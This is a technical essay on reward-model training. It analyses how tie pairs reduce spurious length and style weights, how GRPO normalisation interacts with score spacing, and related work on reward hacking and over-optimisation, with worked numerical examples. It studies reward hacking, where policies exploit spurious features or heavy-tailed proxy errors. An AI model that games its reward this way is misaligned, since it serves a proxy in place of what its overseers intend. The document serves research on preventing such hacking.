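$$w_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{a_s - (S_{cs}/S_{cc})\,a_c}{S_{ss} - S_{cs}^2/S_{cc}}.$$

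The quantity $(S_{cs}/S_{cc})\,a_c$ is how much longer than losers we would expect winners to be if length only correlated with quality. Length gets a positive weight only if the actual difference is larger.

The supposedly negligible set includes an important case, in which annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and judge by quality alone. For small margins, the actual length advantage then equals the expected one, and the spurious weight is zero however strongly length and quality correlate. This also holds without the small-margin approximation, because a logistic model with the right features recovers the true weights from unlimited data, including the zero for length.

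This doesn't contradict Moya and colleagues' theorem, which doesn't assume Bradley-Terry annotators, but it does narrow the theorem's practical meaning. A correlation between length and quality doesn't produce a lasting spurious weight unless something also makes winners longer than their quality explains. Annotators may like length for its own sake, although the assumption about preferences rules this out. The network's features may capture only part of quality, in which case length can help predict the rest. Stopping training early has a similar effect, because the first steps raise the length weight in proportion to $a_s$ and only later steps bring it back down. Each of these conditions is plausible in real preference data, so the theorem's conclusion may well hold there, but for reasons not stated in the theorem.

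### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Theorem 5.3 concerns a model that trains on pairs from one distribution, $P$, and then faces pairs from another, $Q$. Let $J_Q(w)$ be the average log-probability that a model with weights $w$ gives to the preferred response in $Q$. The theorem compares the trained weights $\hat w$ with the best weights for $Q$, written $w_Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

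$$J_Q(w_Q) - J_Q(\hat w) \;\le\; \big[J_Q(w_Q) - J_Q(w_P)\big] + \kappa\,\Gamma_n, \qquad \Gamma_n = 2\beta\sqrt{\frac{2\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}} + B\sqrt{\lambda}.$$

Unlimited data from $P$ would produce the weights $w_P$, $n$ is the number of training pairs, and $d$ here is the number of features. $B$ limits the size of the weights, λ is the strength of an added penalty on large weights, and κ depends mainly on how $P$ and $Q$ differ. More training pairs shrink $\Gamma_n$, which measures estimation error, but they cannot reduce the bracket, which does not contain $n$.

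If winners in $P$ are longer than their quality explains, additional pairs from $P$ only pin down the resulting length weight more precisely. Whether the weight does harm depends on $Q$. As long as the average quality difference stays the same, the change in the objective between $P$ and $Q$ is approximately

$$J_Q(w_P) - J_P(w_P) \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,w_s\,\big(a_s^{Q} - a_s^{P}\big).$$

A model with a large length weight therefore does as well on new data as on old while the length statistics stay the same, but does worse when the length gap between winners and losers shrinks.

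The split into two terms would hold for any model that is trained on one distribution and used on another. It is informative here because Theorem 4.1 identifies a source of error in the bracket. During RLHF, the policy can itself cause the change in distribution by writing longer answers to raise its score. However, Theorem 5.3 treats $Q$ as given and does not describe a policy that keeps moving towards whatever the reward model overrates. It also requires that feature differences in $Q$ do not vary much more than the training data can account for, a condition that strong optimisation could break.

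### What ties add to the equations

Moya and colleagues propose tie training as a remedy. It adds pairs of equally good responses with different spurious features and picks the winner of each pair by coin flip. The expected gradient is the same as with soft labels of 0.5, so the theory also covers SoliReward's loss.

In an ideal tie the quality difference $x_c$ is zero. The coin flip makes a longer response win as often as it loses, so the average length difference between winner and loser is zero too. Such ties therefore add nothing to $a_c$, $a_s$, $S_{cc}$ or $S_{cs}$. They add only to $S_{ss}$. Let $p$ be the share of win-lose pairs in the mixed data and $T$ the average squared length difference in the ties. The equations then contain $p$ times the old averages and second moments, except that $S_{ss}$ becomes $pS_{ss} + (1-p)T$. The spurious weight shrinks by the factor

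$$\frac{w_s^{\text{with ties}}}{w_s} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)T}, \qquad R = S_{ss} - \frac{S_{cs}^2}{S_{cc}}.$$

$R$ is the part of the length variation that quality does not account for. The causal weight does not shrink in the same way, but moves towards $\tfrac{2}{\beta}\,a_c/S_{cc}$, the value it would have if length were not an input to the model. Training would fail entirely only on a dataset with no win-lose pairs, because nothing in it would indicate that higher quality is better. Liu, Pan and colleagues' reward models trained on ties alone failed in this way.

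Theorem 6.2 generalises this to many features and has three parts. Adding ties reduces the overall size of the spurious weights, measured by how much they contribute to the variation in margins. It also limits the loss from a change in the spurious statistics. Finally, a bound like that of Theorem 5.3 holds for the mixed data, with a smaller shift term. Corollary 6.3 puts a number on the reduction for the case in which all spurious features vary equally and independently, with variance $\lambda_0$ in the win-lose pairs and $\sigma^2$ in the ties:

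$$\frac{\lVert w_s^{\text{with ties}}\rVert}{\lVert w_s\rVert} \le \frac{p\lambda_0}{p\lambda_0 + (1-p)\sigma^2}.$$

With 75% win-lose pairs, 25% ties and a variance ratio $\sigma^2/\lambda_0$ of 5, the bound is 0.75/(0.75 + 1.25) = 0.375, so the ties remove at least 62.5% of the spurious weight. If the spurious features varied no more in the ties than in the win-lose pairs, the guaranteed reduction would be only 25%. With 10% ties and a ratio of 5, the bound is 0.64, which guarantees a 36% reduction. A few ties with large differences in length can therefore reduce the spurious weight more than many ties with small ones.

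The theorem and the corollary assume a regularity condition, which Moya and colleagues state in an appendix. Their solution for the spurious weights contains a vector that combines mean bias and leakage, and the condition requires that adding ties does not enlarge this vector. They need this condition because ties weaken the link between causal and spurious features but also change the matrix inverses in the formula, which could in principle offset the benefit. With a single spurious feature and ideal ties, the condition always holds because the shrinkage factor above is below 1 whenever $T$ is positive.

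With several spurious features, ties can increase one feature's weight even as they reduce the weights' overall size. Suppose length and the number of bullet points are unrelated to quality but closely related to each other. Within win-lose pairs, the average squared difference is 1 for each feature, and the average product of the two differences is 0.9. Winners lead by an average of 0.50 in length and 0.45 in bullet points. In units of $2/\beta$, win-lose training gives length a weight of 0.50 and bullet points a weight of zero. If developers then make 30% of the data ties that vary only in length, with an average squared difference of 4, the length weight falls to 0.05 but the bullet-point weight rises to 0.41, so the model has replaced one proxy with another. If the ties instead vary independently in both features, with an average squared difference of 4 in each, the weights are 0.15 and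 0.12.

Developers therefore need tied pairs whose responses differ in many ways. Moya and colleagues suggest editing the spurious feature when it is known, or rewriting responses to vary several likely features, such as verbosity, style and formatting, while preserving the content. When developers have no candidate features, they can pair responses to different prompts, since these differ in many respects. SoliReward similarly pairs passing videos from different prompts.

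### Ties that are not quite ties

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the two responses being equally good. It applies the equations above and does not come from the paper. Let winners lead by 1 in quality and 0.8 in length on average, and let the second moments be

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In units of $2/\beta$, the causal weight is (2 × 1 − 1 × 0.8)/3 = 0.40 and the spurious weight is (2 × 0.8 − 1 × 1)/3 = 0.20. Mean bias adds 0.53 to the spurious weight and leakage subtracts 0.33. If the average length lead were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the spurious weight would be zero.

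If ties make up 30% of the data, with a length variance of 4, and the tied responses are equally good, the second moments of the mixture are 1.4 for quality, 0.7 for the product and 2.6 for length. The average leads are 0.7 for quality and 0.56 for length, and the weights become 0.45 and 0.09. The table also shows the result when the tied responses differ in quality, independently of length.

| Training data | Causal weight | Spurious weight | Spurious weight / causal weight |
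|---|---|---|---|
| Win-lose pairs only | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| With 30% ties, equal quality | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| With 30% ties, quality variance 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| With 30% ties, quality variance 2.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| With 30% ties, quality variance 4 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.68 |

The ratio in the last column matters most, because multiplying both weights by the same number wouldn't change any ranking. Slightly imperfect ties improve the ratio almost as much as perfect ones. But once the quality variance reaches 2.5, ties no longer improve it. If tied responses differ as much in quality as in length, the model gives length more weight relative to quality than it did without ties.

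This happens because a coin flip between two responses of different quality trains the model to ignore quality too. Ties that vary equally in length and quality act like a general penalty on large weights. The stronger the penalty, the closer the weights get to being proportional to the average leads of 1 and 0.8, which would give a ratio of 0.8. Training on the win-lose data alone had kept the ratio lower by correcting for the overlap between length and quality.

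The ratio also determines how much the average margin falls if the relation between length and winning reverses, so that winners are 0.8 shorter on average. The margin falls by 57% for the model trained only on win-lose pairs, by 28% for the model trained with perfect ties, and by 70% for the model trained with ties that vary equally in quality and length.

Moya and colleagues accept that exact equality is hard to verify and require only that differences in quality be small relative to spurious differences. How large a difference in quality tie training can tolerate is, they say, an open problem. Equality is debatable even in one of their own examples, which treats a brief hotel description and a longer one with a detailed list of amenities as equally useful. A traveller who needs parking might well prefer the longer one.

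Whether ties help SoliReward therefore depends on the ratio of quality variation to spurious variation among passing videos. The pass threshold narrows the range of quality by removing the worst videos, and pairing across prompts widens the range of everything else. Both lower the ratio, which favours the method unless a pass only marks a subjective threshold.

### Judges who favour the same feature

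So far the quality differences within ties have been unrelated to length. They may instead be systematically related to it, because the judge likes long answers. Such a judge calls two responses equal when the longer one is somewhat worse but its length makes up for the difference.

Let $k$ be the amount of quality the judge would give up for one extra unit of length. In the example, with 30% ties and the same length variance of 4, ties from a judge with $k = 0.25$ lower the ratio of spurious to causal weight from 0.50 to 0.34. With $k = 0.5$, the causal weight stays at 0.40 and the spurious weight at 0.20. With $k = 1$, the ratio rises to 0.86. Training on ties therefore moves the model's length bias towards the judge's, which helps only if the judge's bias is weaker than the one the model already has.

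The match at $k = 0.5$ is expected because, for small margins, Bradley-Terry annotators who value length half as much as quality would produce average leads in the ratio 1 to 0.8. If the same annotators also label the ties, the ties contain no new information about the bias. Moya and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that spurious features do not affect preferences, but in practice sycophancy and verbosity may well arise because judges like them.

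The same difficulty underlies an objection about fallible judges. The most important correlation may be between what looks good to a judge and what is good. Tie training could address it only with pairs that are actually equally good, which the judge cannot identify. Defenders of the method concede this. They present it as a remedy for models that learn the wrong features from correct labels, not for incorrect labels.

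Training on ties can still help if developers have a better judge for the ties than for the rest of the data. Suppose the win-lose labels come from quick judgments that correlate at 0.8 with true quality, and the ties come from slow, careful judgments that correlate at 0.95. Pairs that the careful judge rates as equal can then reduce the reward model's reliance on features that impress only the quick judge. Errors that both judges share will remain, so the gain may be small if their errors are very similar. The size of the gain has to be measured, because it depends on how the errors of real judges overlap.

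Adding ties weakens spurious correlations by changing the dataset, which could be criticized as close to cheating. But to remove a correlation by hand, a developer would have to know the feature and measure it in every response. Labeling ties by coin flip breaks the link between the label and every feature in which the tied responses differ, including features nobody has thought of. This only works if someone can find the ties, so developers have to judge whether responses are equally good instead of listing spurious features.

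### Slight preferences and aimed preferences

A developer who can find nearly equal responses could also compare them more closely, decide which is slightly better, and train on that label. This would keep some information about quality that a coin flip discards. But the benefit disappears as the responses approach equality, because the difference in quality then has almost no effect on the margin. The labels also cost more, and a judge is most likely to fall back on length or tone when making fine distinctions.

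Suppose that, in the example, the tied 30% of pairs are exactly equal in quality and the two responses always differ by 2 in length. If coin flips pick the winners, the spurious weight is 0.09. If a judge picks the longer response 60% of the time, the weight is 0.15. At 70%, the two weights return to 0.40 and 0.20, their values without ties, and above that the extra pairs do harm. If the average leads in the win-lose data were smaller, a weaker preference for longer responses would be enough to do harm. The same calculation applies to annotators who must pick a winner between equally good responses and tend to pick the longer one.

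Developers can also use aimed preferences, which are pairs constructed so that the better response has less of the spurious feature, such as a short correct answer and a long flawed one. Let $g$ be the amount by which the spurious feature raises the longer response's score, and ignore the difference in quality. An aimed preference reduces this gap with a gradient of $\sigma(g)$, while a tie reduces it with an average gradient of $\sigma(g) - \tfrac12$. At a gap of 0.5, these gradients are 0.62 and 0.12. At a gap of 4, they are 0.98 and 0.48, so a tie with one random label has only about half the effect. If developers include every tied pair in both orders, the two gradients at that gap add up to 0.96, which nearly matches the aimed preference but takes two training examples.

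Aimed preferences work only for features that developers can name and manipulate, and they can push a feature's weight past zero. If all the tied pairs in the example became aimed preferences with a negligible difference in quality, the spurious weight would fall from 0.20 to −0.17, and the model would penalize long responses. The gradient of a tie reaches zero when the two scores are equal, so ties cannot overshoot this way. A developer could use aimed preferences first for a known and measurable bias, and rely on ties for features that are harder to identify.

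### Beyond small margins

All the formulas for the weights assume scaled margins well below 1. A margin of 1 corresponds to a predicted win probability of 73%, and a margin of 0.3 to 57%. Strictly, the theory describes a model early in training, or one whose data are so noisy that its predictions stay near 50%. Reward models that clearly separate good responses from bad ones are outside this range. The invented example is also outside it, because its typical margin (the root mean square) is 1.5 when training uses only win-lose pairs. Dividing both average leads by ten would reduce this margin to 0.15 and scale all the weights in the table by the same factor, so the ratios in the last column would not change.

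For larger margins, Moya and colleagues replace the constant ¼ in the approximation with the average of $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. At a margin of 2 this average is 0.105, which would make the weights 2.4 times as large as the linear formula predicts without changing their proportions. They report that the corrected formula matched the size of the spurious weights in a linear simulation, whereas the uncorrected formula underestimated it. The correction is an approximation, not a theorem, and the guarantees about ties do not extend to it.

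Ties may matter more at large margins than the linear theory implies, because the win-lose gradient fades there while the tie gradient does not. If the network can separate SoliReward's passing videos from the failing ones, the win-lose loss has no finite optimum, and the scores of passing videos can keep rising at different rates. Ties counter the resulting differences in score, whatever feature causes them. Moya and colleagues' experiments with neural networks and a small language model test whether ties still reduce reliance on spurious features outside the linear setting.

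## What more even scores do to the policy update

Training on ties can make a reward model score good responses more evenly, but the policy learns from advantages, not from the scores themselves. Lian and colleagues argue that the policy benefits too. They say that win-lose training creates outliers among equally good videos, and that these outliers get very large advantages, so the policy overfits to whatever they have in common. More compact scores should then lead to smaller advantages, lower-variance gradients and more robust updates.

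They trained their policy on groups of eight videos with a version of GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which cancels part of the effect they describe. The calculations below use invented scores and do not come from their paper.

### What the division cancels

If tie training shrank every score in a group to a tenth of its value, the numerator and the denominator of the group-normalised advantage would both shrink tenfold, and every advantage would stay the same. For any group of $G$ scores that are not all identical,

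$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}{\operatorname{std}(r)^2} = 1.$$

The mean squared advantage is therefore one under every reward model. (If the code divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation, the value is 7/8 for a group of eight, also a constant.) More even scores cannot make all the advantages smaller, because if the top sample's advantage shrinks, others must grow.

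The same identity also weakens the claim that more compact scores lower gradient variance. Each sample contributes its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. If these gradients have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions, the squared length of the whole update depends only on the mean squared advantage, which the identity fixes, so compact scores leave it unchanged. They could still lower the variance if samples with outlying scores also had unusually large gradients, but that would have to be measured.

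More even scores can only change how a fixed total is divided among the samples. The largest advantage a single sample can have is $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 2.65 in a group of eight, which it reaches when the other seven scores are equal and lower.

### One outlier among eight videos

Suppose four videos fail and score −2, three pass and score 2, and a fourth passing video has a spurious feature that raises its score to 6. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 2.78, so the outlier has an advantage of 1.98 and each ordinary pass has 0.54. If tie training lowers the outlier's score to 2.4, the advantages become 1.14 and 0.95. The outlier's share of all positive advantage falls from 55% to 29%, close to the 25% it would have if the four passing videos counted equally. This example is the most favorable case for the SoliReward argument, and it fits the smaller advantages that Lian and colleagues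 observed for top-ranked videos.

A large enough outlier can even make the update reduce the probability of good videos. If the outlier's score exceeds 18, the group's mean exceeds 2, and the ordinary passing videos get negative advantages.

When all eight videos pass, however, lowering the outlier's score can leave its advantage unchanged. If seven videos score 2 and one scores 6, the outlier's advantage is 2.65. If the outlier scores 2.4 instead, the standard deviation falls from 1.32 to 0.13 and the advantage is still 2.65. In the table, each group has one outlier and a varying number of failing videos, and the rest are ordinary passes.

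| Failing videos | Outlier's advantage at score 6 | Outlier's advantage at score 2.4 | Ordinary pass, outlier at 6 | Ordinary pass, outlier at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.33 | 1.84 | 0.90 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 1.98 | 1.14 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 2.65 | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

A single failing video preserves the protection, because its low score keeps the standard deviation large. If no video fails, the leftover gap of 0.4 is the only difference in the group, and dividing by the standard deviation scales it up to full size. The protection therefore fades as the policy gets better at passing, because more groups have no failing video. If every video passes independently with the same probability, 0.4% of groups have no failing video at a pass rate of 50%, 17% at 80% and 43% at 90%. Above a pass rate of about 92%, most groups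 have none.

Other differences among the passing videos can preserve some of the benefit of ties. Suppose the seven ordinary videos score from 1.7 to 2.3 in steps of 0.1 because they differ in quality. If tie training lowers only the outlier's score, from 6 to 2.4, its advantage falls from 2.62 to 1.53. If tie training instead shrinks all the differences tenfold, including the genuine ones, the advantage stays at 2.62. In a group without failures, ties therefore help only if they shrink the spurious differences more than the others, which means lowering the ratio of spurious to causal weight from the linear theory.

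### Training without the division

Ties have a stronger effect in algorithms that keep the size of the score differences. If GRPO only subtracts the group's mean, the outlier in the all-pass group has an advantage of 3.5 when its score is 6 and 0.35 when its score is 2.4. PPO gives the same advantages if its value function predicts the mean score for each prompt.

Many PPO implementations normalise advantages over a whole batch of prompts. Suppose half the groups in a batch look like the one with four failures and half like the all-pass group. When tie training evens out the scores, the advantage of the outlier in the all-pass group falls from 1.61 to 0.24, because the failing videos elsewhere in the batch keep the standard deviation large.

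Developers who use GRPO could get part of this benefit by adding a constant to the group's standard deviation. With a constant of 0.5, the all-pass outlier has an advantage of 1.92 when its score is 6 and 0.55 when its score is 2.4. In each of these variants, real differences among passing videos also have less effect on the update, and a KL penalty of fixed strength has relatively more.

### Scores that are too close together

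*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) traces reward hacking in image generation to scores that are too close together, which is nearly the opposite of the SoliReward diagnosis. Reward models often give almost identical scores to similar images from one prompt. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of these scores, so trivial gaps become large advantages, an effect the paper calls "illusory advantage".

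In a tightly clustered group, the score differences are as small as the factor multiplying them is large, so the update is no larger than other updates. But it is equally large whether the differences reflect quality or noise. The all-pass group is an example of this problem, and tie training would make such tight clusters more common.

Wang and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt. With HPSv2 as the reward model, the score kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated from around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores varied less within groups, and training with it failed earlier. This fits the theory, though two reward models can differ in many other ways.

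Their remedy is to compare every pair of images in a group and use each image's win rate as its reward. They attribute the benefit to the larger variance of win rates, but the normalisation cancels that variance as well, so the benefit must come from the shape of the distribution. When a group of eight has a strict ranking, the win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, and the top image always gets an advantage of 1.53, even if every image in the group is good. An outlier cannot exceed this value, however high its raw score is.

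One of their experiments comes close to testing the effect of score spacing alone. They kept UnifiedReward as the reward model and converted its scores into win rates, which changes the spacing between scores in each group but not their ranking.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
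| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 |
| Win rates from a pairwise reward model | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

The first two columns measure how well images follow the prompt, and the last two come from reward models not used in training. Sample images show much less darkening with win rates than with raw scores. This supports SoliReward's idea that the spacing of scores can lead to hacking even when the ranking stays the same. But the measured gains from spacing alone are small, and most of the improvement on UniGenBench came from switching to a reward model that compares images directly.

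Win rates and ties also differ in how they score near-equal samples. A strict ranking of eight equally good images still gives one an advantage of 1.53 and another −1.53, so the ranking helps only if the comparisons are mostly right or their errors average out. A consistent bias toward dark images would not average out, but some random errors evidently do, since flipping 10% of the comparisons at random lowered the UniGenBench result only from 69.46 to 67.92.

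### Slower learning

Compact scores may also slow down the improvement that developers want. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how training speed depends on the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least of order

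$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

The bound holds for both the true reward and the proxy, even when the reward model is perfectly accurate. When the variance is low, the gradient is small, and it grows slowly because the higher derivatives are small too.

In the all-pass group, lowering the outlier from 6 to 2.4 cuts the variance from 1.75 to 0.0175. If all prompts had such scores and nothing else changed, the lower bound on training time would become 4.6 times as large. In the group with four failures, the variance falls only from 7.75 to 4.22, and the bound would become 1.2 times as large. Training a reward model on ties can therefore slow a strong policy's training much more than a weak policy's. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that which of two reward models is better depends on the policy being trained.

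In their main experiment, the researchers trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters using RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. They used a high-quality reward model as the true reward, then made a second one from it that kept the same ranking but put the scores closer together. This second model was perfectly accurate but had low reward variance. The policy trained on it improved much more slowly than policies trained on reward models with 59% to 66% accuracy on the policy's own responses. After one epoch (one pass through the training prompts), the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including the compressed one, which the researchers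 designed to be accurate but to produce slow improvement.

Win-tie pairs are meant to slow learning among equally good responses, where a policy has nothing to gain and can only pick up spurious features. Razin and colleagues also found that true reward levelled off sooner with the faster proxies and could later decline because of reward hacking. Slower learning is a real loss if responses that both pass still differ in quality. The loss is smaller under GRPO than the theorem suggests, because the theorem describes training without group normalisation, and dividing by the group's standard deviation restores the size of the update even if the scores are nearly equal.

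An experiment in SoliReward shows the same tension. Lian and colleagues added a loss term that trains the reward model to classify videos as pass or fail. Accuracy barely changed, but the average margin between passing and failing videos fell from 3.72 to 2.97, and the policy trained on this model was worse. They conclude that a large margin is essential. GRPO would cancel a uniform 20% reduction in the margins, so the harm must have come from the relative spacing or the order of the scores. Their explanation is that classification squeezes scores into two points and hides subtle differences in quality. Win-tie pairs also squeeze the scores of passing videos towards a single point, which is harmless only if the differences among those videos do not matter.

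### Rare and extreme scores

A KL penalty is the usual safeguard against a policy optimizing for extreme scores, but it fails under some conditions. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as true quality plus an error. Their results depend on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$.

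If heavy-tailed errors make the reward itself heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. To see how, take a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of responses with a reward above $t$ to $c/t$. Because each of them earns more than $t$, they add at least about $c$ to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most about

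$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(\text{reward}>t)},$$

which goes to zero as $t$ grows, because under a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy need be no better than the reference model. If the error is light-tailed too and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the result reverses, and loosening the penalty makes the expected quality as high as one likes.

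This is a strong argument for flattening spikes in the score itself. Kwa and colleagues note that a penalty on divergence cannot prevent the policy from exploiting a heavy tail, whereas a light-tailed or bounded reward can. Tie training lowers high scores, but it acts directly only on the responses in its pairs. Responses in the far tail are so rare that few of them appear in any dataset, so whether their scores are flattened too depends on how the network generalises.

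Existing reward models may not have the problem. Kwa and colleagues used two language reward models to score 30,000 random token sequences, and one of the two to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The score distributions looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous case on random text. The best sequence they found with an adversarial search scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text. But it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence (nats are units of information based on the natural logarithm) and raise average reward by about 0.02.

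GRPO itself also limits the influence of rare spikes, because no sample in a group of eight can have an advantage above 2.65. Frequent moderate overestimates are the more relevant danger for SoliReward. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Light-tailed errors independent of quality should have prevented it, so they suspect that the errors depend on quality and that responses that exploit the proxy tend to be worse.

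### Finer distinctions at the top

Ties erase differences among the best responses, and according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, those are the differences that a reward model most needs to get right. They assume that the true quality of the reference model's responses is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that the proxy score is some rearrangement $f$ of true quality with the same distribution. With β as the strength of the KL penalty, the optimal policy then has an average true quality of

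$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,q(u)\,du, \qquad w(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv},$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of a response with proxy score $u$. The weight $w(u)$ grows exponentially with the proxy score and so favours the top of the scale. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of proxy scores receives 63% of the weight. The KL divergence is the same for every $f$, so all the harm from a wrong ordering shows up as lost quality.

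Zhang and colleagues computed how several patterns of error in the proxy affect the win rate against the reference model. If the proxy reverses the order of the best responses, the win rate looks acceptable at first but collapses as training moves the policy further from the reference model. The win rate quickly approaches the best achievable one if the proxy ranks the top 10% of responses correctly, even when it misgrades all the rest.

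The formula for the optimal policy covers ties, although their theorem does not. Suppose the proxy gives the same score to the best fraction $p$ of responses and ranks the rest correctly. As the KL penalty goes to zero, the optimal policy produces only these tied responses, in the same proportions as the reference model, and average quality approaches $1-p/2$.

| Proxy's treatment of the best responses | Final quality, top 10% affected | Final quality, top 50% affected |
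|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tied | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Reversed order | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Tying all responses above a threshold loses little quality when few responses pass and a lot when half of them do, provided that quality varies continuously above the threshold. In return, ties limit how far the policy moves, because it can gain no more reward once all its responses are in the tied set. The KL divergence stops growing at $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of responses that are tied, or 0.69 nats when half are. Ranking the top responses randomly would give the same average quality as tying them, but the policy would keep moving towards whichever responses happened to rank highest.

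*Chasing the Tail* models the proxy score as a function of true quality alone, so two equally good responses always get the same score. This leaves out the error that win-tie pairs are meant to correct, where a spurious feature makes one of two equally good responses score higher. The theorem supports the view, also part of the SoliReward argument, that errors among the highest-scoring responses matter most. It therefore does not show that ties are the wrong way to reduce those errors.

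The experiments support making finer distinctions between responses. Zhang and colleagues used a rubric for each prompt, a list of weighted criteria, and rewarded each response according to the weighted share of criteria it met. A language model refined each rubric by comparing two responses and adding criteria that distinguished them. The researchers trained the policy from Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, then used GPT-4.1 to compare its answers with those of the stronger Qwen3-8B.

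| Rubric | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health prompts | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined on one pair of good responses | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined on one pair of great responses | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined on four pairs of great responses | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined on four diverse pairs of great responses | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

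The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Longer runs on health and finance prompts also reportedly showed less over-optimisation. By design, GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the win rates measure how well the policy learned that model's preferences. HealthBench, a medical test with criteria from experts, is a more independent check and mostly shows the same trend. None of the comparisons includes a reward model trained on ties, and better example responses may have improved the rubrics in ways other than separating the best answers.

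*Chasing the Tail* also suggests a way to reconcile the two approaches. According to Zhang and colleagues, rubrics are designed to exclude irrelevant features, whereas a reward model trained directly on excellent responses from other models may learn their superficial features. Ranking the best responses more finely is therefore useful if the reward depends on the right features, and training on ties is one way to make an ordinary reward model depend less on the wrong ones.

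When the reward can be trusted, developers may want to give outliers more weight than GRPO does. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the policy to raise the probability of exceeding each of many reward thresholds, which emphasises rare, high-reward samples. Its tests include maze navigation and code optimisation, where a program can measure success. Flattening the top scores in such tasks would discard the samples the policy could learn most from.

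Judging videos is less exact. When five annotators compared videos in pairs for Lian and colleagues, their raw agreement was 55%, compared with 77% for pass-or-fail verdicts. Having annotators rank passing videos would therefore probably add a lot of noise. But some qualities, such as how closely a video follows a detailed prompt, can keep improving above the pass threshold. For these, careful comparisons of the best videos could preserve information that would be lost in a tie.

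## Experiments with planted spurious features

In ordinary preference data, nobody knows exactly which features are spurious, so researchers cannot directly measure how much a model relies on them. Moya and colleagues therefore generated data in which they chose which features determined quality and which were only correlated with it. They trained models with and without ties, then kept, removed or reversed the correlation and checked how often each model scored the better response higher. They tested linear models first, which come closest to the theory's assumptions, then a small neural network and a language model.

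### Linear models

The linear models had five causal and five spurious features. As long as margins stayed small, the learned spurious weights approached the values predicted by the theory. In a second simulation, the annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model and judged by the causal features alone, and the margins grew too large for the theory to apply. The spurious weights rose above the predicted values and then fell, but they were still too high after 15,000 training steps. This fits the earlier calculation that such annotators produce a spurious weight early in training, which further training slowly removes.

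The correction for larger margins matched the learned weights in a third simulation. This supports the formula, but it is not evidence that training on correct labels creates spurious weights, because the annotators in that simulation valued the spurious features and the spurious weights reproduced their preferences.

More data of the same kind did not make the linear models robust. As the training set grew from 200 to 50,000 pairs, accuracy on similar data rose slightly, while accuracy under reversed correlation levelled off just below 50%. The listed settings do not explain this plateau, because they make the labels depend only on the causal features, and a linear model with enough such labels should learn to ignore the spurious features.

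In this test, the spurious features varied five times as much in the ties as in the win-lose pairs. Adding ties shrank the weights on these features in close agreement with the theory, which predicts that they fall to 17% of their original size when half the data are ties.

Ties did not damage the causal weights. Moya and colleagues found that adding ties brought these weights about 80% closer to those a model learns when it cannot see the spurious features, while their overall size changed much less. Near-ties produced the same pattern, but these pairs were very close to equal, since their causal features had only 2% of the variance of their spurious features. In the earlier worked example with quality and length, ties stopped improving the ratio of the two weights when the variance of quality reached about 60% of the variance of length.

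### A small neural network

The neural network was a small reward model that scored a response from its features. A second, fixed network mixed the features first, so no single input was purely causal or purely spurious. To make a tie, Moya and colleagues kept a response's causal features and reversed the sign of its spurious ones.

After training on win-lose pairs alone, the network chose the better response only about 25% of the time when the spurious correlation was reversed, which is worse than guessing, because it followed the spurious features. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs made no real difference. When ties made up 25% of the data, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose to about 70%, and accuracy on data like the training set did not fall. Ties had little effect in small training sets, where random estimation error was the larger problem.

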